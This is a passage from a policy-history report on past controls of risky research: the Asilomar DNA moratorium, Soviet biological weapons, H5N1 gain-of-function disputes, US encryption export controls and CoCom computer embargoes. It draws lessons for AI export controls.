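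Commercial competition soon strained the arrangement. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. Rules about one method could also steer researchers to another. Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided the strictest containment by assembling the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. A Harvard team that started from human cells had to travel to a British defence laboratory at Porton Down in 1978 to find the required facilities, and lost the race.

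### Who was missing from the room

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is less its rules than its model of scientists governing themselves, which gave them autonomy for a while but also led to "reactive distrust". He had developed the argument with two co-authors in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In their view, the organisers considered only the risk they knew best, an organism escaping from a laboratory, and left out weapons, ethics, patents and the deliberate release of modified organisms. People later fought over several of these questions, above all in the long dispute about genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

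The guest list supports the criticism. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists opposed to genetic engineering, sent a document but no representative. One member, Jonathan King, told an interviewer that a lone left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". According to Cobb, Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said that most participants read the document and threw it away.

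Berg replied in 2008 that geneticists had gone on to push their research to its limits without endangering public health. The narrow agenda can also be defended on practical grounds, since 150 people could agree on laboratory containment in four days but could hardly have agreed on crops and patents too. But this does not explain why the public had no part in the containment question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, heard evidence. After several months the panel recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, which suggests that lay people could have handled the matter a year earlier.

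### The Soviet weapons programme

The conference's most serious omission was biological weapons. Baltimore said in his opening remarks that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the conference would not discuss that use. A working group that included Richard Novick, a campaigner against such weapons, wanted the final statement to call for a treaty ban on altering microbes for any military purpose. Some participants objected that this touched on freedom of inquiry. The organisers left it out, and Berg substituted a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available.

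Three respected Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). A photograph at the National Library of Medicine shows the chief of their delegation, the head of a molecular biology institute in Moscow, talking with another researcher. In April 1972 their government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The organisers treated the treaty as a reason to leave weapons off the agenda.

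The Soviet Union was expanding its germ-weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A paper from the National Defense University explains that members of the Politburo and the general staff made the decisions, and that even managers inside the programme lacked the clearance to know about them. They gave the codename Ekology to research on weapons against animals and crops, and Ferment to research on weapons against people, which was under way before Asilomar.

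Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and drug factories. *Nuclear blindness*, an account of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, puts Biopreparat's cost at 1.5 billion roubles or more in its first 15 years, a large sum for biology but small compared with the cost of nuclear weapons. The defence ministry also kept its own laboratories, with perhaps another 15,000 workers. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent, mainly the microbes that cause plague, anthrax, smallpox and a few other diseases. Biopreparat also had orders to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had been among the strongest advocates of this.

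Foreign governments suspected some of this. The United States had watched the programme for decades, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials blamed a military plant, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, the American biologist who had done most to persuade President Nixon to give up germ weapons, found the meat story plausible for years. He later led the team that traced the outbreak to anthrax carried downwind from the plant.

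Defectors revealed details of the Soviet biological weapons programme that outside observers had been unable to learn. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western analysts had supposed, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and said the network employed more than 30,000 people. According to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that same year that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme since the Convention began, and that it was still active. Russian officials later retreated from the admission, and foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories.

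### Why the treaty failed to stop it

The Convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Whether work is banned also depends largely on its purpose. A country may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines or protective research, so a fermenter in a drug factory is not by itself evidence of a breach.

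Coe and Vaynman's inequality helps to show how weakly the treaty deterred cheating. It assumes that a cheat who succeeds is exposed. A plague programme can succeed and stay hidden, which reduces the punishment side of the inequality from δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S to δτS. The chance of detection, τ, was also small because there were no inspectors. The surplus S was probably modest too, because the United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and seemed unlikely to rebuild its programme if the treaty collapsed.

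Inspections might have raised τ, though it is uncertain by how much. Soviet officials let British and American visitors into four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 but concealed most of what mattered. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheats while exposing defence research and company secrets. Biological weapons present the combination that Vaynman and Volpe consider difficult, in which the weapon looks like civilian technology and the industry is widespread.

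Contact between scientists did not fill the gap. In October 1986, Lederberg led a US National Academy of Sciences delegation to Moscow for two days of talks with Soviet colleagues on biological weapons and their control, according to *Meeting of the Delegations of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences* (1986). The Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, directed by Ovchinnikov, hosted them.

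### Did Western restraint help the Soviet programme?

The dates do not support one version of this charge, that the moratorium gave Soviet weapons scientists time to catch up. The Politburo had chosen its course before Berg's letter appeared, and the pause lasted only seven months. It also covered only two types of experiment. Soviet biologists were behind the Americans and learned the techniques largely from Western journals, so a longer pause would have given them less to learn from. They gained far more from the West's openness than from the pause, and the Asilomar participants extended that openness by promising to share their safer strains with all interested investigators.

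A stronger criticism is that the organisers of the Asilomar conference missed a chance to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention by not addressing weapons. Cobb thinks those at the conference lacked an understanding of the danger, which Meselson would have brought had he attended. But in 1980 the treaty's members confirmed, as the working group had wanted, that it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet programme continued regardless, since clearer wording was of little use without a way to check compliance.

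The strongest candidate is Nixon's 1969 decision to give up American germ weapons before there was a treaty, when he could have traded them for inspections. A threat to resume the programme might also have made cheating riskier. But Soviet negotiators also resisted intrusive inspections in nuclear arms talks, where the Americans had a great deal to trade. Alibek recalled that his superiors had never believed the American renunciation. If so, they were responding to an imagined American programme, and a real one would have given them more reason to build. The evidence on this point is mainly recollections, so it cannot settle what the Politburo would have done. Nothing in it suggests that the biologists' seven-month pause played a significant role.

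### Bird flu in 2011

In September 2011, at a conference in Malta, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his group had made the bird-flu virus H5N1 able to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and pass on influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result, and NIH had funded both projects. H5N1 seldom infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

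Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their work settled whether H5N1 could ever spread easily among mammals, which some virologists had doubted. Knowing that it could, they said, would give governments more reason to prepare vaccines and watch for worrying changes in wild strains. Critics answered that few countries tested enough birds to spot such changes in time, and that flu evolves too unpredictably for a list of known mutations to help much. They also warned that a laboratory accident, or someone copying the work, might start a pandemic.

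Estimates of the accident risk differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used past records of laboratory infections to estimate the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier accounted for the extra precautions at his own laboratory and calculated in reply that it would cause less than one onward infection in 33 billion years. The gap comes from different assumptions about how well precautions work when people are tired or careless, and a few years without an accident at one laboratory would not show which estimate is more accurate.

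In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the methods. On 20 January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to allow a public discussion. They later extended the pause until January 2013. The advisory board reversed its position after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in the spring and early summer of 2012, while the pause was still in effect.

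The signatories, who included the people with the most to gain from resuming the research, ended the pause themselves, declaring that it had served its purpose. Those who depended on US money waited a little longer, until NIH had new funding rules. Unlike the Asilomar participants, the signatories had no agreed scale for matching precautions to risk.

### An export licence for a scientific paper

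The Dutch government learned about Fouchier's work largely from the controversy in the United States. It had no law for stopping a dangerous paper and saw an export licence as its only option, according to a timeline from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. EU rules control knowledge about certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves, so officials argued that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export and needed a licence. No European government had required this of scientists before. Fouchier at first refused to apply, but later did so under protest. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

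Officials granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper after some amendments, according to DutchNews' *Controversial bird flu virus will be published in Science after all* (2012). Erasmus Medical Center still challenged the licence requirement in court, arguing that the work was basic research, which the rules exempt. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. The ruling meant that similar H5N1 studies would also need a permit in future, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015. The judges found that the lower court had no live dispute to decide, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it.

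The case left the principle open. The licence requirement gave a government only a few weeks of control over one manuscript. It came too late to stop the knowledge from spreading, because Fouchier had already presented the main finding in Malta and an American journal had the text. However, the prospect of a criminal charge may make other researchers consult officials earlier.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

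The US government restricted this research through its grants. In the summer of 2014, staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples, and other staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked other researchers to pause voluntarily. NIH halted 21 projects, exempted ten of them over the next three years, and commissioned a study of the research's risks and benefits. In December 2017 it lifted the pause, and a federal panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually.

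COVID-19 reopened the argument because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen harmful new properties. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended studies concerned antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen.

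The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) set the permanent rules. Earlier policies had mostly relied on lists of pathogens and extra review. The new one covers every biological agent and ends federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or seriously risks any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it defeat immunity, and recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. A single independent body must review borderline proposals. Researchers must assess their own work before they apply, and one who fails to recognise and report a forbidden result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

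Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and notes that it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that other supporters of tighter control fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. One of them, Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. The penalties give her view some support, because a researcher who misses a danger risks five years without grants, while one who sees a danger that isn't there risks nothing comparable. The cautious course is therefore to avoid the subject. The American Society for Microbiology would rather have the government invest in safer buildings and training, according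 to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The government can still restrict little beyond the research it funds. It concedes that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation, though institutions that receive federal grants must report such work. It will not fund life-science research in "countries of concern", but it cannot stop those countries from funding it themselves. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed replacing the guidelines that began in 1976 with a policy covering all biohazards.

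### Compliance, rivals and costs

Biologists complied in both episodes, including those with the most to lose. The bird-flu signatories included Hualan Chen, who ran a leading flu laboratory in Harbin, China. She competed with the other signatories as a fellow scientist, and she kept the same pledge. Her group published its own work on hybrid bird-flu viruses in May 2013, a few months after the pause ended. The Soviet government, a different kind of rival, already had a weapons programme in 1974 and used gene splicing once its scientists had learned how.

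The gene splicers used their moratorium better than the flu researchers did. They left Asilomar with a common scale of risk, and by 1976 they had a weakened strain of *E. coli* that NIH would certify. The flu researchers held meetings for a year, but the size of the risk remained as disputed as before. The funding pause of 2014 led to a long study and a review panel, but the panel worked in private and had considered only a few projects by the time COVID-19 appeared.

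Neither moratorium is known to have prevented a disaster. The hazards that worried Berg turned out to be small, so his pause probably averted little, though nobody could have known that in 1974. How much the bird flu pause averted depends on whose estimate of the accident risk one accepts. Scientists in both cases were worried about accidents and, with bird flu, also about misuse by outsiders. Neither pause addressed military use, which was a large gap, as the Soviet programme shows.

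Berg's moratorium delayed a few experiments by seven months and was followed by some years of rules that proved stricter than necessary. It may have made up for this by calming the public. The American bird-flu measures have disrupted research more. About ten projects lost three years after 2014, and the 40 that NIH suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026.

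## Controls on encryption, 1977–2000

In 2012 Dutch officials demanded an export licence for Ron Fouchier's bird-flu paper. An American official had tried the same approach with cryptographers in 1977. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Between 1977 and 2000 the US government tried both voluntary review of research papers and export controls on products. Computer scientists later measured some of the damage that the export controls had done to security. Nobody has made a similar measurement for the physicists' secrecy or the biologists' pauses.

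### Why governments feared public encryption

Until the 1970s only governments did much serious work on codes. In the United States most of this work took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, lists the government's fears about open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, or learn that their existing ciphers were weak and replace them. Published ideas might also help someone break American codes, some of which ran on equipment dating from soon after the Second World War.

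The NSA could cite American codebreaking's strong record. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) credits American codebreakers with a large part in the victory at Midway in 1942. During arms talks in 1972, the NSA read the Soviet negotiating positions, which helped American diplomats win a treaty on missile defence.

The NSA had to read foreign messages and protect American ones, and in 1973 these two jobs came into conflict. The National Bureau of Standards wanted a public cipher for government computers, and the result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES). According to the NSA's own declassified history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), some NSA staff feared that a good cipher would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. Others pointed out that the Soviet Union was already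 listening to the telephone calls of American defence firms. The agency decided to help IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, while pressing for a shorter key. IBM had planned 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they compromised on 56.

Academics then solved a problem that had helped keep strong encryption in government hands. To exchange secret messages, two people had needed to share a key beforehand, which is hard to arrange on a large scale. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Government cryptographers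 had secretly found the same technique five years earlier. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's grant application, but Johnson reports that the agency missed the threat because the wording was so general.

### The NSA and the academics

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote from his home address to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting papers at its upcoming symposium on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some students' papers, because a university might not pay to defend a student in court.

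The Patent Office had clearer legal powers. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, officials lifted both orders within the year.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director the month of Meyer's letter, first sought a law creating a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic work for up to five years. His lawyers drafted a bill, but Johnson found no evidence that anyone in Congress seriously considered it. Inman then tried persuasion. At Berkeley, he and a hostile faculty talked past each other for an hour, until a vice-chancellor asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth, and they began to discuss compromises.

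As a result, the National Science Foundation paid for a study group of academics, administrators and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and to journals at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to five reviewers, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but neither authors nor journals would have to comply. The group had rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Hellman voted for the plan. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

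Accounts differ on how researchers responded to the scheme. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, found only two worrying, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce calls the scheme a failure that researchers had all but ignored, though he takes this from a book published in 1982. Wallerstein's count is better evidence, since the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year. But a few institutions may have submitted many of the papers he counts. MIT, for example, already sent the NSA all its cryptography papers when it circulated them to colleagues.

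The review had some success because the field consisted of a few dozen people who mostly knew one another. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would escape review as companies hired more cryptographers. As the field grew in the United States and abroad, authors had less and less reason to consult an American agency. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Merkle had already shown it to other researchers, and a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

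### Encryption as a munition

American law classed encryption devices as munitions, along with tanks and missiles, so anyone exporting them needed a licence from the State Department. The rules also covered "technical data", a term so broad that Pierce could hardly tell what it excluded. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. Their memo was not binding, but in practice the rules affected products much more than papers.

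The controls cost little at first, since American firms exported only $1.8 million worth of cryptographic devices in 1979. By the early 1990s, however, encryption was becoming a common feature of office software, and web browsers soon included it too. In 1992 officials and software firms agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number.

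| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export limit) | 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits (strong US browsers) | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Keys at the 40-bit export limit were weak enough for amateurs to break. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. RSA keys had a separate export limit of 512 bits. They need to be longer because an attacker can factor a number in the public key instead of trying every possible key.

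Browser makers offered an edition with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for users abroad, according to a 2015 Popular Science article. Two editions cost more to maintain than one, and firms had to check where each customer for the strong edition lived. Many Americans ended up with the weak one. Browsers abroad also had to connect to American servers, so Netscape designed SSL, the protocol that sets up an encrypted connection between a browser and a server, to handle both strengths and choose the strongest that both sides supported. As a result, servers in the United States supported weak encryption too.

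The controls also moved work abroad. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the American company RSA Security hired foreign programmers because it could import strong encryption more easily than export it.

### PGP, the Clipper chip and Bernstein

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files. It spread abroad over the internet almost at once. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

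In April 1993, the Clinton administration offered the Clipper chip as a compromise. The NSA designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher that used 80-bit keys. Each chip also had its own unique key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent an access field containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's unique key. Police with a court order could obtain both halves of the unique key, decrypt the field and listen to the call.

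A receiving chip would work only if the access field passed a validity check. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found that this check used a checksum (a short number calculated from the data) of only 16 bits. A user could therefore try random fields until one passed, which took about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. This took about 42 minutes on the hardware Blaze tested, too slow for most telephone calls but practical for email. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the police could not decrypt. Criminals could also buy other products, and foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone that American officials could tap. The administration had given up on the chip by 1996.

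Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She also found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it made people ask permission before they spoke. An appeal panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. In April 2000 another appeal court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without ruling on the export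 rules themselves. The lawsuits put the rules at much greater legal risk but did not settle whether they were lawful.

By then the controls were also losing support for commercial reasons. Johnson cites a 1994 study that found 1,952 encryption products from 33 countries, so foreign buyers could buy elsewhere. In 1996 the government moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that had backed Bernstein, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed firms to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and lifted most limits on open-source code.

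### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015, researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA showed that the export-grade options programmers had left in their software after 2000 were unsafe. Old browsers might still have needed the options, and they had seemed harmless because new browsers no longer requested them.

In their attack, called FREAK, the attacker sits between a browser and a server, perhaps on a public wireless network. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA. The server replies with a signed 512-bit key. Because of a bug, browsers from Apple, Google and others accepted this key even though they had not requested it. An attacker who factored the key could then read and alter the connection. Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored such keys in about seven and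 a half hours each, for $104 in rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key until restarted, so an attacker could break it once and use it for days. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

Matthew Green reported that 36.7% of 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Popular Science reported that 12.2% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable.

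Logjam, which another team published two months later, exploited a flaw in the connection procedure rather than a bug in the browser. The procedure did not require the server to sign a statement of which encryption strength it had chosen. The attack worked on export-grade versions of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key, and 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Nearly all of them used one of two standard 512-bit primes. After a week of calculation for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. A third attack that relied on export-grade encryption, DROWN, affected 25% of popular sites in March 2016, according to Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

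These percentages count exposed servers, and nobody knows how many people were attacked. The export rules weren't the only cause, since programmers wrote the FREAK bug and site operators had 15 years to switch off the old options. But without the rules there would have been no deliberately weak keys to fall back on. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concludes that the rules weakened the protocol's design so much that they harmed people using modern encryption.

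### What the controls achieved for intelligence

Although the export controls failed to stop PGP, their defenders could reasonably argue that they still kept many messages readable. Most people, including most intelligence targets, use whatever encryption comes with the products they buy, so keeping strong encryption out of popular products can work even if any determined person can download something better. The large American firms shipped products with weak 40-bit encryption abroad for most of the 1990s, so the controls probably helped the NSA for some years. The records that would show how much foreign traffic they kept readable are mostly secret.

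It is hard to say how much the controls helped keep traffic readable. Most web pages still loaded without encryption until about 2017, long after the limits had gone, so cost and indifference also played a part. The Soviet Union, the most important target for much of the period, designed its own ciphers and did not need American ones. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicate that, even after liberalisation, the NSA could still read some encrypted traffic between private networks.

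Even in 1982, some of the government's own reasoning weighed against restricting encryption. Wallerstein records a concern that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by manipulating computer data, which strong commercial encryption would help prevent. A National Academy of Sciences review that year concluded that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

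### What carries over to AI

An open-weight model resembles PGP in that it cannot be recalled once it has been uploaded. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective for this reason, and notes that existing controls have been narrow and have covered only closed models. The legal obstacle to encryption controls also applies partly to AI. The reasoning in *Bernstein* would protect a researcher's paper or training code fairly directly, but it applies less well to a model's weights, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation.

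The main difference between encryption and frontier AI is hardware. A student could write Snuffle on an ordinary computer, but training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, so the United States has concentrated on controlling China's access to AI chips. Cremean expects even hardware controls to bring only limited benefits. AI developers can also host their own models, whereas encryption products had to run on the customer's computer. Governments can therefore restrict a finished model, as the US order of June 2026 did, without having to stop copies that are already circulating.

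Encryption is also mainly defensive, so weakening it exposed the people who relied on it. An AI model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so the case for restricting it is stronger. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a guide to governing AI.

### Who complied, and at what cost

The large software firms complied with the export rules, although they had the most sales to lose. Academics cooperated with the NSA's review for a time. Activists and some individual programmers worked around the rules.

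The controls had many targets rather than a single rival. Foreign experts could read about RSA from the late 1970s, and anyone abroad with internet access could get PGP from 1991. Ordinary customers abroad generally had to wait until 2000 for strong encryption in American products. The NSA used part of this time to start a grant programme for unclassified cryptography, and Hellman was one of the first applicants. The government's main attempt at a lasting solution was the Clipper chip, which hardly anyone bought.

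The controls targeted military and intelligence threats, and may have reduced them by keeping some foreign messages readable. But they made misuse by third parties easier, first because customers got 40-bit keys and later because weak options remained on millions of servers. American firms also lost sales and moved some programming abroad. The NSA lost the trust of many academics, who suspected it of hiding a weakness in DES. Outside researchers did not work out until the early 1990s that the agency's changes had made the cipher stronger.

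## Western controls on computers for the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

Unlike the encryption controls, Western controls on computers mainly targeted one rival state, the Soviet Union, and covered machines it struggled to build itself. They are the closest precedent for today's US controls on AI chip exports to China.

### How CoCom worked

In November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test, the United States and its West European allies agreed to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It started work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members had probably never put their agreement in writing. They also kept its business secret, because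 publicity might have forced some governments to leave.

At first the United States could use aid to put pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under an American law, countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc risked losing aid, though no president ever cut it off for this reason.

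CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and dual-use industrial goods, and members argued mainly about the industrial list. They embargoed some industrial items, allowed others in limited quantities, and allowed the rest if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. In the 1970s it was about 150, and computer equipment was among the most common entries.

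A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception. Delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and any member could block one, though members seldom did. In 1977 the delegates rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Yet American firms made about half of all requests, probably because they led the world in computers. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

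A government could still defy a CoCom refusal by invoking its national interest, but an American official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years. More often, governments avoided submitting awkward sales to CoCom.

### The decision to copy IBM

The Soviet Union built good early computers despite the embargo. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, reports that its first stored-program electronic computer, the MESM, was working in 1951. It was the first in continental Europe and came two years after Britain's. But Soviet planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, while American firms sold them to offices and improved them to suit customers.

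By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of its System/360 machines. These formed a family, so a program written for a small model would also run on a larger one. Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000 machines in the Ural-10 series, the first Soviet attempt at such a family.

In 1966 the Moscow institute leading work on a replacement praised the System/360 in its first report, according to the Virtual Computer Museum. The Soviet government announced the new family, known as Ryad ("series"), in December 1967 and, after talks with its East European allies, settled on IBM's design. The main attraction was that Ryad machines could run software that IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars writing. Goodman thought the West could not effectively withhold these programs because thousands of sites around the world had copies.

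Soviet and East European engineers still had to build hardware that could run them, which took as long as IBM had needed to develop the original. *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, an American intelligence summary, estimated that the project was at least three years behind schedule.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the Soviet lag by comparing the dates when each country first delivered equivalent products. The first row below comes from Goodman and the others from the CIA.

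| Technology | Date | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1951 | 2 years (behind Britain) |
| IBM-type mainframes | 1970s | 7–8 years |
| Microprocessors | 1984 | 4–6 years |
| Semiconductor memory | 1984 | 3–5 years |
| High-performance disk drives | 1984 | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | 1984 | At least 8 years, with none yet built |

Allowing for quality, quantity and price added about four years to the estimated gap in mainframes. The CIA expected the gap to widen during the rest of the 1980s. In 1987 the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reported that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not seem to be catching up.

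### Why the gap widened

Soviet computing was closest to the West in the early 1950s, when the embargo list was longest, and fell behind over the next two decades, when the list was much shorter. This suggests that the controls did not cause most of the lag, but the comparison is rough. The CIA noted that members relaxed the controls partly because the Soviet Union had learned to make some of the goods. Later computers also needed reliable chips in large numbers, which were much harder to make than a few experimental machines.

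In 1985 the CIA listed only domestic causes for the Soviet Union's problems with computers. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work, so they often duplicated it. Managers gained little by taking risks on new products. Goodman adds that planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so its managers neglected disk drives and repairs. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its computer for three hours a day instead of the standard 15 because the room had no air conditioning and the machine kept overheating.

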